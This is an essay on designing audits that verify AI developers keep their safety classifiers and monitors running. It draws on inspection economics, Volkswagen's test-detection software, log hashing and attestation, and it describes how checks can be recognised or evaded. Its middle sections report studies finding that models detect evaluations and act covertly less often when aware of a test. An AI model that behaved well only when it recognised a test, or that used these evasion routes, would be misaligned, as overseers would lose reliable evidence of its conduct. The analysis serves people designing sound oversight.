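The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, visits them unannounced every 18 to 36 months, according to *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Most doctors therefore can't know which week the inspectors will come, but everyone knows once they arrive. A hospital that does badly may lose its accreditation.

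*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Among patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the other weeks. The two groups had similar characteristics and illnesses.

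After adjusting for the remaining differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. For the roughly 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks, this would mean about 290 fewer deaths, with a range of about 25 to 540. The lower end is close to zero, so the estimate calls for some caution. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the resulting changes. In major teaching hospitals the drop was larger, from 6.41 to 5.93 percent.

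It isn't clear what the staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in rates of a common hospital infection or in the other safety measures they examined. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the effect did not seem to depend directly on anything the inspectors focus on, and that the researchers thought general vigilance might explain it. In Harvard Chan School's *Patients' chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer. Greater vigilance is a plausible explanation, but the researchers inferred it from death rates and did not observe the doctors at work.

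If they are right, an inspection can give too favourable a picture even when nobody intends to deceive the inspector. The staff may sincerely be doing their best that week, and so performing better than they usually do.

### Inflated ratings can still rank providers

Inspections that exaggerate quality may still be useful. Chen and Dillender also asked whether patients do better in homes that inspectors rate highly. Comparing death rates directly would be misleading, because healthier patients may choose better-rated homes. Since people tend to go to a home near where they live, the researchers compared patients who lived closer to a home with an above-median rating with those who lived closer to one with a below-median rating. Within a county, the two groups had about the same risk of dying, judging by their age and medical history, but distance strongly affected where they went.

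In a sample of 5.6 million patients, going to a highly rated home reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent of the average risk. The difference lasted for at least a year. Ratings predicted mortality better among homes that added fewer staff for inspections, as one would expect if the extra staff obscured real differences. Ratings explained only about 10 percent of the variation between homes in their effect on mortality, but they are still useful to a family choosing between two homes.

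Some kinds of citation from inspectors also led homes to make lasting improvements in the cited aspect of care within a quarter or two. Citations with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect.

Inspections can inflate scores without changing the ranking, because every home's score goes up. Suppose three homes would normally score 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, and each scores 10 points higher when inspectors are present. The order is unchanged, so a family can still pick the best one. But if the law requires a score of 75, two homes now pass when only one should.

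The claim that a safeguard is never off is absolute, like the rule that a licensed nurse must be on duty day and night. A regulator who knows that one developer's classifier runs more reliably than another's still does not know whether either runs all the time. All the developers in a ranking may be good enough, or none may be.

Ratings of AI safeguards might not even rank developers correctly. Chen and Dillender suggest that poor nursing homes may be unable to match good ones during an inspection because they lack the capacity. A home can't find a dozen trained nurses overnight, whereas a developer that already has a working classifier can turn it on everywhere within minutes. If every developer did that whenever it recognised a check, they would all score 100 percent, and the results would not show which of them leave the classifier off the rest of the time.

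### Volkswagen's emissions software

Some checks are easy to recognise even if nobody knows when they will happen. Zou cites Volkswagen as an example of what polluters can do when they can anticipate monitoring. In a laboratory emissions test, testers run a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody steers. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

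Random timing would not have helped the regulators here, because the software responded to the form of the test, not its date. More laboratory tests would not have helped either, since the cars would have passed them all. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, where the software could not detect the measurement.

Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI system can end up doing something similar by accident, because engineers have good reasons to treat test traffic differently.

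### Recognisable checks of AI safeguards

Each way in which conduct can change has a counterpart at an AI developer. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Why conduct differs | Field example | What could happen at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know the date | Cleaner air on the days in the EPA's calendar | Engineers put off risky changes until the audit is over |
| Staff notice the inspectors | More nurses during inspections | A request for log access prompts staff to check the classifier first |
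| The check looks different from ordinary activity | Volkswagen's test mode | The auditor's account has its own settings |
| People work harder when watched | Fewer deaths in inspection weeks | Human reviewers read flagged conversations more carefully |

The last row matters for safeguards that depend on people, such as a team that reviews flagged conversations or a rule that two employees must approve access to a model's files. An auditor's presence doesn't by itself make a blocking classifier perform better. For a classifier, the main danger is that the check is recognisable.

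Auditors often use unusual accounts. An ordinary account that sends requests about dangerous pathogens may get banned, so the developer may give the auditor an account with special permissions. These may put the auditor's requests on a different path from customers' requests. If the classifier works on the auditor's path but not on the customers' path, every check will pass. The permissions can also exempt the auditor's account from the classifier, so that the auditor reports a lapse that no customer experienced.

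Test prompts raise a similar problem. Suppose the developer and the auditor agree on a list of 200 prompts that the classifier should always block. Engineers may set the alarm system to ignore these prompts so that it doesn't wake someone every night, and then the checks no longer test the alarms. Or the prompts may end up in the classifier's training data. The classifier then blocks all 200 reliably, even if a change to its threshold has made it miss similar requests that are worded differently. A separate rule that blocks exactly these prompts would be worse, because it could keep blocking them after the classifier had failed.

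The model behind the classifier may also recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of a test than when they were not. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 warns that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

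A model that recognises a classifier audit's test request is more likely to refuse it while the classifier is down, although it might have answered a user who made the request look like ordinary work. The classifier's log would show whether the classifier or the model stopped the request. The difficulty is greater for a monitor that watches AI agents, because an agent that recognises a test and behaves well gives the monitor nothing to catch. The auditor then learns little about whether the monitor was running.

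The auditor can make checks harder to recognise by opening ordinary accounts, paying for them as a customer would, and writing new prompts for each round. Senior managers at the developer can agree to this in advance without learning which accounts the auditor will use. The auditor should keep a dated record of every request and hand it over afterwards, so that the developer doesn't waste weeks investigating the audit as a suspected attack.

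An auditor could also send the same kinds of request through known and unknown accounts and compare the results, much as researchers compared Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road. Suppose the auditor sends 600 requests through each kind of account, and five get past the classifier, all from unknown accounts. If the classifier treated both groups alike, the chance of all five coming from the unknown accounts would be about 3 percent. That would justify a closer look, though not an accusation, because the two kinds of account may have different settings for legitimate reasons.

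### Incentives and errors at AI developers

A developer could save computing power and turn away fewer legitimate customers by running its safeguards less than it claims. But there seems to be no public evidence that any AI developer has turned a safeguard on for an auditor and off afterwards.

Anthropic has attributed the lapses it disclosed to error, and OpenAI has said that its evaluation went unmonitored because it chose to monitor other things first. These explanations come from the companies themselves, but they are believable, and a company can't hide a lapse from an inspector if it doesn't know about it.

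The field evidence therefore shows how people behave when they gain from a good result, but it does not show what AI developers have done. It becomes more relevant if regulators begin to penalize failed checks, because people tend to respond to exactly what a penalty covers. In 2018, Medicare officials announced that a nursing home would drop to the lowest staffing rating if it reported seven or more days in a quarter without any registered nurse. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the number of homes reporting such days then fell by 27 percent, while the number reporting days with some registered-nurse time, but less than the required eight hours, rose by 7 percent. The inspector general saw this as an improvement overall, and it probably was, but some homes seem to have done just enough to avoid the penalty.

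## Random or scheduled checks

If people behave better when they expect a check, an auditor can make checks unpredictable. But random timing has drawbacks, and under some conditions a fixed schedule works as well or better. For an AI safeguard, the choice depends mainly on whether the auditor is worried about accidental or deliberate lapses, and on how much a check reveals about the time before it.

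### An operator who gains from a lapse

Suppose an operator gains g for every day its blocking classifier is off, perhaps through lower computing bills and fewer annoyed customers. If a check finds the classifier off, the operator loses F, which covers any fine and damage to its reputation, and has to turn it back on. Each check shows only whether the classifier is running at that moment.

If the auditor checks every Monday at noon and the operator knows this, the operator can turn the classifier off a minute after each check and back on a minute before the next. It then gets almost seven days' gain a week without ever being caught, so raising the penalty F makes no difference.

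Now suppose the checks follow a Poisson process with an average of λ per day. The operator plans to leave the classifier off for L days, but a check would end the lapse early. The chance of a check during the planned lapse is 1 − e^(−λL), as it is for an accidental lapse. Because a check may cut the lapse short, its average length is (1 − e^(−λL))/λ days. The operator's expected profit is therefore

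g × (1 − e^(−λL))/λ − F × (1 − e^(−λL)) = (1 − e^(−λL)) × (g/λ − F).

The first factor is positive for any L, so only the second decides whether the lapse pays. It doesn't pay if

λF ≥ g.

Each extra day with the safeguard off brings a gain of g and an expected loss of λF. Neither changes as the lapse goes on, because the operator can't use the time since the last check to predict the next one. An operator therefore can't make lapses profitable by keeping them short.

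With one check a week on average, λ is 1/7 per day and the penalty F must be at least seven days' gain, or $350,000 if the operator saves $50,000 a day. The minimum falls to $50,000 with daily checks and to about $2,100 with hourly checks. Automated test requests are cheap, so an auditor can make up for a small penalty by checking more often.

The condition assumes that every check during a lapse detects it. If the operator recognises and evades nine checks in ten, weekly checks need a penalty of 70 days' gain. The chance of discovering a lapse in other ways, such as through an employee's report, adds to λ and so helps the auditor.

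The same arithmetic applies to less serious choices than deliberate cheating. Suppose staff notice on a Saturday that the classifier has failed, and they can either call in an engineer or wait until Monday. If they know the next check is on Tuesday, they can wait without risking F. If checks come at random, once a week on average, each day of waiting carries a 13 percent chance of losing F.

An auditor also has to keep the rate of checks from falling too low at any time the operator can predict. At each moment the operator compares g with F times the current rate, so if the auditor works only office hours, the operator can profit at night. To deter the operator, the auditor must keep the rate at g/F or higher around the clock, and a constant rate of exactly g/F does this with the fewest checks.

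### Finding accidents sooner

Equally spaced checks are better when classifiers fail by accident, because the timing of accidental failures doesn't depend on the checks. A failure at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If T is the length of a gap, the average wait until the next check is E[T²]/(2E[T]), which equals half the average gap plus the variance of the gaps divided by twice their average. Equal gaps have no variance, so no randomised schedule with the same number of checks has a shorter average wait. With Poisson checks, the variance is the square of the average gap, so the average wait doubles, from 12 hours to 24 if there is one check a day on average.

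Nuclear inspectors often have a deadline as well. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, and discovering a diversion is much less useful once the weapon exists. Suppose a diversion takes 30 days and inspectors need to visit before it is complete. If they can visit every 30 days, equally spaced visits catch every diversion in time. If they can make only four equally spaced visits a year, an operator who knows the dates can start a diversion during two months of every three and finish before the next visit.

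In that case the inspectors do better to set a date every 30 days and visit on each date with a probability of one in three. A 30-day diversion always includes one of these dates, so the inspectors have a one in three chance of discovering it in time, no matter when it starts. Poisson visits at the same average rate would give them a 28 percent chance.

This scheme works for nuclear material because any material removed from the site is still missing when the inspectors arrive. It would not work for a classifier that an operator can turn on for each possible inspection date and off again afterwards.

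### Checks that reveal the past

The case for random timing is weaker if a check can reveal earlier lapses. If the auditor reads a complete and reliable log every Monday, the operator can't hide a lapse by turning the classifier back on before the check. An operator that cheats would therefore do best to leave the classifier off all week, gaining seven days' g and losing F. A penalty equal to seven days' gain is enough to deter it, as with random weekly checks.

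*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer who commits in advance to a plan of costly inspections and fires a worker whose past shirking is discovered. Work makes a breakthrough more likely and a breakdown less likely, and either event ends the project. The employer wants the cheapest plan that keeps the worker working throughout. If an inspection reveals all past shirking and work does not affect how long the project lasts, periodic and random inspections cost the same.

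Predictable inspections are cheaper when work mainly produces breakthroughs, because someone who shirks delays the breakthrough that would end the project and so can expect to still be there when the inspector comes. When work mainly prevents breakdowns, random inspections at a constant rate are cheaper. A distant inspection is then a weak threat, since a careless worker may cause a breakdown and lose the job before it happens, so the employer needs some chance of an inspection at every moment. With Ball and Knoepfle's illustrative figures for the maintenance case, the best periodic plan costs about a third more than the best random one.

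An AI safeguard resembles maintenance because it is meant to prevent harm. But the argument for random inspections depends on a breakdown being fairly likely before the next inspection. Anthropic found no clear misuse after its biology classifiers lapsed for eleven months, so for a classifier of that kind, the risk of a breakdown gives the auditor only a slight reason to prefer random checks. That risk matters more for a monitor of AI agents with access to live systems, because an unmonitored agent could do visible damage within hours.

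A better reason for random checks comes from an extension of the model in which the evidence of shirking disappears after the worker returns to work. If it disappears quickly, random inspections are best, because the worker could shirk and then return to work just before a scheduled inspection. A classifier without reliable logs is an extreme case, since turning it back on immediately removes the evidence that it was off.

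### Operators who report their own lapses

Achim and Knoepfle's *Relational enforcement* (2024) adds self-reporting. In its model, an operator can fall out of compliance despite its best efforts. The operator notices immediately, while the inspector has to pay for each inspection. The inspector can impose fines, but their size is limited because the operator can leave the business.

In the best arrangement Achim and Knoepfle find, the inspector visits at equal intervals as long as the operator reports that it is compliant. An operator that reports a failure pays one fine immediately and a further fine for as long as the failure lasts, and the inspector stops visiting until the operator reports that it is compliant again. The immediate fine grows with the time since the last inspection, so an operator gains nothing by keeping quiet in the hope of fixing the problem before the next visit. Achim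 and Knoepfle compare this with a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations early.

Fixed schedules do better with self-reporting in this model because the inspector cannot commit to a plan. Once it trusts the operator's reports, it learns nothing from an inspection and is tempted to skip it to save the cost. If inspections have fixed dates, the operator notices a missed one and stops making an effort, so the inspector has good reason to turn up. With random dates, the operator can't distinguish a skipped inspection from a long gap. If the inspector could commit to a random plan, that plan would be strictly cheaper than the fixed one, even with self-reporting.

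Inspectors can make such a commitment in several ways. In Germany, the European Central Bank or the supervisor BaFin schedules bank audits and the Bundesbank carries them out, so the body that orders an audit doesn't bear its cost. An agency that oversees many firms can inspect a fixed proportion of them and publish the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the twelve months to April 2021.

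An auditor of a few AI developers has no such crowd, but it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its schedule at the start of the year. The fingerprint is a short code that doesn't reveal the dates but would no longer match the schedule if anyone changed them. When the auditor publishes the schedule at the end of the year, everyone can see whether the auditor followed it.

Fixed schedules also depend on compliance changing slowly. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, as the link between today's conduct and the state at the next inspection weakens, the cost of enforcing compliance through predictable inspections grows without limit, while the cost of doing so through random ones falls. A nuclear plant's equipment or a bank's risk controls may stay in the same state for months, but a classifier can change state in seconds. Predictable checks are therefore a poor way to verify that a classifier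 is running, even for an inspector that finds commitment difficult.

The model assumes that operators always know when they have failed, so it fits AI developers less well. Self-reports can reduce the number of inspections needed to find lapses that a developer already knows about, but they do not help find lapses it has not noticed, such as the one on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms.

Even for known lapses, the developer has to gain from reporting them. Suppose a developer discovers and repairs a lapse that lasted L days. If it keeps quiet, there is a chance h that someone finds out later, in which case it pays F. If it reports the lapse, it pays a smaller amount f for certain. Reporting is worthwhile only if

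f ≤ h × F.

But f also has to be at least g × L, or the developer could profit by deliberately switching the classifier off and then reporting it. For a ten-day lapse with a 20 percent chance of later discovery, f must be at least ten days' gain and F at least 50 days' gain. If the auditor relies on live checks alone, it can't detect a lapse that has already been repaired, so h is close to zero and the developer has no financial reason to report.

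Self-reporting without enough inspection can be dangerous. Achim and Knoepfle cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. A congressional investigation blamed the crashes largely on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the regulator.

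### Mixing fixed and random checks

An auditor may want to learn about a safeguard as well as deter misconduct. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose income depends on its reputation for quality. The firm pays no fines, but each inspection makes its current quality public. Quality tends to persist and can fall even when the firm does its best.

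If the regulator only wants the firm to make an effort, random inspections at a constant rate are cheapest. If effort is less of a problem and the regulator mainly wants information, periodic inspections are best, because an inspection soon after the last one would reveal little. If both matter, the best plan gives each firm a "holiday" after an inspection, during which it will not be inspected again. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random, at a constant rate. Varas and colleagues point out that a regulator can do this with two lists, one of firms on holiday and one of firms it may inspect at any time.

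Poor quality tends to persist and may still be there at the next inspection, so firms do not slack during the holiday. But an operator that knew the dates of a holiday could switch a classifier off undetected and turn it back on before the next inspection. The assumption that problems persist fits features of a safeguard that change slowly, such as the skill of the staff who review flagged conversations, or the range of dangerous requests that a classifier recognises. An auditor could review these by appointment once or twice a year and use random checks to find out whether the classifier is on.

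### Limiting the longest gap

Auditors often want an upper limit on the time between checks, which a Poisson schedule doesn't provide. One check at a random moment each day is a good way to find accidental failures, but an operator that notices the checks can exploit it. After a check at nine in the morning, the operator knows it can leave the classifier off until midnight without being caught. On average, it has twelve such hours a day.

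Paxson mentions the alternative of drawing each gap at random between zero and a fixed maximum, with every length equally likely. For checks that average one a day, the maximum would be 48 hours. Just after a check, the rate of further checks is half the average, and it rises from there, so the auditor can deter an operator by doubling the penalty. The operator can tell that a check is coming as the gap nears 48 hours, but it can only use this knowledge to make sure that the classifier is on.

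The table compares four schedules, each averaging one check a day. The last column assumes that the operator notices every check after it has happened and knows how the auditor chooses the times.

| Schedule | Average time to find an accidental failure | Longest gap | Penalty needed to deter lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same time every day | 12 hours | 24 hours | No penalty is enough |
| A random moment in each day | 14 hours | 48 hours | No penalty is enough |
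| Gaps drawn evenly between 0 and 48 hours | 16 hours | 48 hours | 2 days' gain |
| Poisson | 24 hours | No limit | 1 day's gain |

Drawing the gaps between checks uniformly at random, up to a maximum, seems the best of these schedules for an outside auditor, unless the penalty is very small. It finds accidental failures a third sooner than a Poisson schedule and still leaves the operator no safe time to turn the safeguard off. The developer can separately test its own classifier at fixed one-minute intervals, because it has no reason to hide the times from itself and mainly wants to find accidental failures quickly.

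Paxson prefers Poisson sampling for measuring the internet partly because a fixed schedule is open to manipulation. If part of a network can briefly change its behaviour, measurements at predictable times may record only the changed behaviour. Only exponentially distributed gaps, as in a Poisson process, make the time of the next measurement completely unpredictable.

Random checks become partly predictable if the auditor fixes their number. If a contract provides for exactly twelve checks a year at random times, the operator knows after the twelfth that no more will come until January, which is four weeks away on average. The auditor should keep the total secret or let it vary from year to year. An auditor who samples requests instead of moments can have a program select each request with the same small probability, which is just as hard to predict.

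In *Network performance measurement with periodic streams*, Raisanen, Grotefeld and Morton (2002) defend equal spacing for some purposes. Internet calls send data at regular intervals, so regular test packets show what a caller would experience. To make these tests harder to anticipate, Raisanen and colleagues require a random starting time for each run and a limit on its length. An auditor could likewise send a classifier one request a second for ten minutes, starting at a random moment. This would reveal brief dropouts under heavy load that single checks usually miss, but the whole run would provide little more evidence than one check about the rest of the year.

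### Unannounced access

Random timing is of little use if the auditor has to ask for access first. IAEA inspectors travel to nuclear sites "sometimes at a moment's notice" (IAEA, 2022). Lu's *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time* proposes a plan in which IAEA inspections can begin at any moment. The plan aims to meet set goals for the probability and timeliness of detection, possibly with significantly less inspection effort.

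How much notice an inspector can safely give depends on how long it takes to hide a violation. A factory running without a required filter might need weeks to install one, so a day's warning would not help it much. A developer may be able to turn on a classifier within minutes, so even an hour's notice could make a check worthless. The auditor therefore needs working accounts, permanent permission to read the logs, and a contract that settles the legal questions, all in place before any check.

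### Disruption, secrecy and long gaps

Surprise inspections can disrupt the work of the people they inspect. Lu and Teichmann claim in *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* that random selection can make nuclear inspections less intrusive overall while meeting the same detection requirements. For a classifier, an automated test request disturbs almost nobody. A trial under heavy load or a full examination of how requests travel through the developer's systems needs engineers, and may interrupt urgent repairs if the auditor arrives unannounced. It makes sense to schedule these in advance and run only the quick tests without warning.

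A random schedule also has to stay secret. If five people know it and each has a 2 percent chance of letting it slip, the chance of a leak is nearly 10 percent. An operator that learns the dates can prepare for each check, just as it could with a published schedule, and the auditor may never find out because every check will be clean. The auditor can keep the schedule inside a program that sends the requests without showing anyone the times. Drawing each gap only after the previous check would leave no list to steal, but the auditor then couldn't publish the fingerprint of the whole schedule in advance.

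Another drawback of Poisson schedules is the occasional long gap. An auditor who checks once a week on average should expect two or three gaps of more than three weeks in a year, and the longest will typically be about a month. If a serious lapse happens in that month, a regulator may find it hard to explain that the auditor was following the plan. An auditor who sees a long gap developing may also be tempted to add a check. If the operator can guess this, it knows that a lapse is less likely to be caught just after a check than later, and random scheduling was supposed to prevent that kind of knowledge. The auditor can avoid month-long gaps, and still calculate what penalty is needed, by including a maximum gap in the plan from the start.

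## Records that cover the time between checks

Whether an auditor checks at random or on a schedule, most of the year passes between checks. A log can cover that time if the safeguard writes to it continuously. With a complete and accurate log of a classifier's work, the auditor can count the lapses instead of inferring them from a sample, but first has to establish that no entries are missing or altered.

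### A record for every request

The classifier has to log every request it reads, including harmless ones, because auditors can't tell from a log of blocked requests alone whether it was running the rest of the time. Each entry needs the request's number, the time, the route, the classifier's version and the verdict. At 100 bytes an entry, logging 400 million requests a day takes about 15 terabytes a year, which a large developer can store cheaply.

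Numbering requests in sequence lets an auditor see when one is missing from the log. If the log goes from request 4,517 to request 4,519, the auditor knows that 4,518 is unaccounted for, even if nobody kept a copy of it. The servers that run the model should assign the numbers, since every answered request passes through those servers. If the classifier numbered requests as it read them, a request that bypassed it would get no number and leave no gap.

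Numbering does not reveal entries missing from the end of the log. If the last entry is from two o'clock, either the classifier stopped then or users stopped sending requests. Engineers distinguish the two with a heartbeat, a short signal that a system sends at fixed intervals while it is working. If the classifier sends one every ten seconds, a longer gap means the classifier or its connection has failed. Heartbeats are most useful on routes with little traffic, where an hour without requests may be normal.

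A heartbeat sent by a separate program on the same machine may continue after the classifier has crashed. It is better to test the whole path every ten seconds with a request that should be blocked, and to send the heartbeat only if the classifier's verdict stopped that request. That makes about 3.15 million tests a year on each route. The developer can easily recognise these tests, so they are good for finding accidental failures but not deliberate evasion.

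### Why an absence of alerts is not evidence

A log with no flags can be evidence that a classifier was off. Suppose that a working classifier would flag one request every ten days on average on some route. A month without flags has a 5 percent chance of happening if the classifier is on and is certain if it is off. An auditor who began with a 1 percent suspicion that the classifier was off all month should therefore raise it to 17 percent. The absence of flags can never make a lapse less likely, because a classifier that isn't running raises none. If flags are very rare even when the classifier works, their absence provides almost no evidence either way.

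If a separate alarm goes off when the safeguard fails, the absence of an alarm is better evidence that the safeguard is working, but only if the two fail independently. Suppose a safeguard fails in 1 percent of months and the alarm catches 99 percent of failures. After a month without an alarm, the chance that the safeguard had failed is about 1 in 10,000. If one failure in five also disables the alarm, the chance rises to about 1 in 500, and making the alarm more sensitive hardly reduces it. Anthropic's lapse on its human-feedback platforms involved a shared failure of this kind, since one setting turned off both the blocking and the logging.

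A fault can stop the classifier and its log at the same time. An alarm that goes off when heartbeats stop arriving will catch this, provided the alarm runs on a separate system with its own settings.

### Logs that reveal later edits

A developer that controls its own log could delete an embarrassing entry or add a missing one. Cryptographic hashes make such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. In a hash-chained log, the code for each entry also depends on the code for the entry before it:

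h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i).

Changing entry 1,000 changes its code and every later code. The developer could recompute all of those codes, so an outsider has to hold a recent one to compare against. If the developer sends the auditor the latest code every hour, the developer can rewrite only the past hour's entries without being caught. The auditor learns nothing about users' requests from the code.

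To verify one entry in a chain, the auditor may have to recompute millions of codes. Developers can avoid this by arranging the entries in a tree. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code remains. If a day has 400 million entries, the developer can show that one of them belongs to the tree by supplying 29 codes, which total less than a kilobyte. Public logs of website security certificates use the same method.

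A hash chain stays intact even if some entries were false when written, for example because a faulty program recorded that the classifier read a request when it didn't. As with a change log, tamper evidence also doesn't reveal events that were never recorded. The auditor can test for both problems by sending ordinary requests from accounts the developer doesn't know about, then looking them up in the log. If 300 such requests all have correct entries, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of requests lack a correct entry.

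### Air monitors that stop on bad days

Even a well-run log has gaps, and the auditor needs a rule for handling them. US air-quality regulation shows how a lenient rule can go wrong. States typically have to collect at least 75 percent of a monitor's scheduled readings each quarter. The EPA ignores the missing days, which amounts to assuming the air was as clean on those days as on the others.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested that assumption. They began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, someone closed two of three lanes to the George Washington Bridge in political revenge, jamming traffic for five days. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap since it was installed about a decade earlier. The EPA investigated and attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

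One gap is weak evidence, so Mu and colleagues looked at 21 pollution alerts that the city issued between 2007 and 2014. Local governments issue alerts based on their own forecasts, so the alerts show when officials expected bad air. The monitor normally produced data on 88 percent of scheduled days, but on alert days the figure was 28 percentage points lower.

They then repeated the test for 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. They compared each monitor's drop around real alerts with its drops around randomly chosen dates, so that a merely unreliable monitor wouldn't stand out. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Within the same state, a monitor was 64 percent more likely to be suspicious if its county was already violating the air standards.

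Mu and colleagues also estimated that fine particles exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the annual standard, on 23 percent of the days for which the suspicious monitors had no data. EPA officials suggested to them that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance before a pollution episode. Whatever the agencies' motive, the recorded average is too low.

### Counting missing records as lapses

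Mu and colleagues also use a simple model to explain which days go missing. Suppose a period has N days, and the operator reports r(v) days in violation and r(c) days in compliance. Each report costs c to produce. The operator pays a penalty P for reported violations and a penalty M for missing days, so its total loss is

P(r(v)) + M(N − r(v) − r(c)) + c × (r(v) + r(c)).

Each additional missing day or reported violation adds a larger penalty than the one before. The operator then reports every day only if the penalty for the first missing day is at least c plus the penalty for the last reported violation. A rule that lets a quarter of the data go missing without penalty fails this condition, and the operator will leave out the violations first.

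The Acid Rain Program, under which American power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, has a stricter rule. In an interview with Resources, Zou said that the EPA fills gaps with the highest recent reading when too much data is missing, and that the rate of data compliance is very high. Under the written regulation, the substitute value depends on how complete a plant's data is. A plant with at least 95 percent of its hourly readings can fill a gap of up to a day with the average of the readings on either side. Below 90 percent, it has to use the highest value from its last 720 hours of data, and below 80 percent, the highest concentration it could emit. Plants need a permit for each ton they emit, so a long gap costs them money.

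For a classifier's log, the simplest equivalent is to count every missing record as a lapse, much as financial auditors count an item as a failure if they can't test it. The developer then gains nothing by deleting the record of a lapse, because the total of lapsed and missing records stays the same. Deleting a clean record raises the total. The auditor can publish the result as a range. If the log shows lapses on 0.02 percent of requests and has no entry for another 0.05 percent, the lapsed share is between 0.02 and 0.07 percent. Under a rule that ignores gaps of up to 25 percent, the classifier could lapse for 91 days a year without a single lapse appearing in the log.

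This rule is hard on a developer whose logging fails while its classifier keeps working. The auditor could accept evidence from a separate system, such as the gateway's own copy of the verdicts. Or the gateway can withhold each answer until the log has stored the entry. A logging fault then interrupts the service but leaves no gap in the record. Developers may not want to risk an outage for every product, but the risk seems reasonable for a safeguard against biological weapons.

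Auditors should also look at when the gaps occur. Suppose 1 percent of a year's hourly records are missing, including 29 of the 240 from the ten busiest days. If the gaps were random, only two or three would be missing from those days. Either the system fails under load or somebody turns part of it off when computing power is short, and the auditor should find out which.

### Proofs that a server still holds a file

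Cryptographers have studied a similar problem in data storage. A customer who pays a company to store a file wants to check that the company still has all of it, without downloading it. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposed a solution based on sampling. The customer divides the file into blocks, computes a short tag for each, and gives the company the blocks and tags. Later, an auditor names some blocks at random. The company combines those blocks and their tags into a short proof, which it can't feasibly produce without the blocks.

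A longer version of the work, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks, 1 percent of which the company has corrupted. Asking for 460 random blocks detects this with more than 99 percent probability. The formula is the same as for random checks of a classifier (1 − 0.99^460 ≈ 99 percent), and the result hardly depends on the size of the file. The cryptography makes each check hard to fake but does not reduce the number of checks needed.

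Sampling rarely catches the loss of a single block, so Ateniese and colleagues add redundancy that lets the customer rebuild the file if a few blocks are lost. To do lasting damage, the company would have to corrupt many blocks, which the spot checks would very probably detect. With reasonable settings, the chance of a successful attack falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. Safeguard failures can't be repaired this way, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer once a user has it.

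A proof of possession applies only to the moment when the company answers. Between two proofs, the company could move the file to a cheaper and less reliable service and fetch it back in time for the next. *Proof of Storage-Time* (Ateniese, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a whole period, such as a month. The auditor sends one challenge at the start and can then go offline. The company computes a proof and feeds it into a delay function, a calculation that takes a known time even on many computers. The result determines the next challenge, so the company can't work through a month of challenges in an afternoon. At the end of the period, it submits a short proof that it answered every challenge in turn. For a 64-megabyte file stored for a month and checked hourly, preparation takes less than four minutes.

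This still does not cover the time between challenges. The extension relies on the assumptions that moving the file away and back so often would cost the company more than keeping it, and that the company has no computer much faster at the delay calculation than the auditor expects.

The assumption about cost doesn't hold for a classifier, because someone can turn it off just after a challenge and on again just before the next at almost no expense. The developer could also pass every storage proof by keeping the classifier's weights on a disk, without running it on any traffic.

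A developer could instead have the model's servers encrypt each answer and give only the classifier's program the key. A user who receives a readable answer then has evidence that it passed through that program. The auditor still has to verify that the program judges each answer before decrypting it.

### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation lets an auditor verify what program a remote machine is running. When the machine starts, a chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor who knows the hash of the approved software can check the signature and confirm that the two hashes match. If the approved software sends every request through the classifier, and nobody can alter the software while it runs, the auditor can conclude that the classifier was in use on that machine the whole time until the next restart,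 which no number of separate checks can show.

Besides verifying the approved software's hash, the auditor has to read the code for conditions under which it skips the classifier. On Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, the requests carried a setting that turned the classifier off. Attestation would have shown the approved version running for all eleven months, even though that setting kept the classifier off.

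Attestation also doesn't cover machines that the developer leaves off the list. The developer can cover those by encrypting the model's weights and releasing the key only to machines with the approved software. This protects well against an employee who sets up a server and forgets the classifier, but less well against a dishonest developer, which could keep an unencrypted copy.

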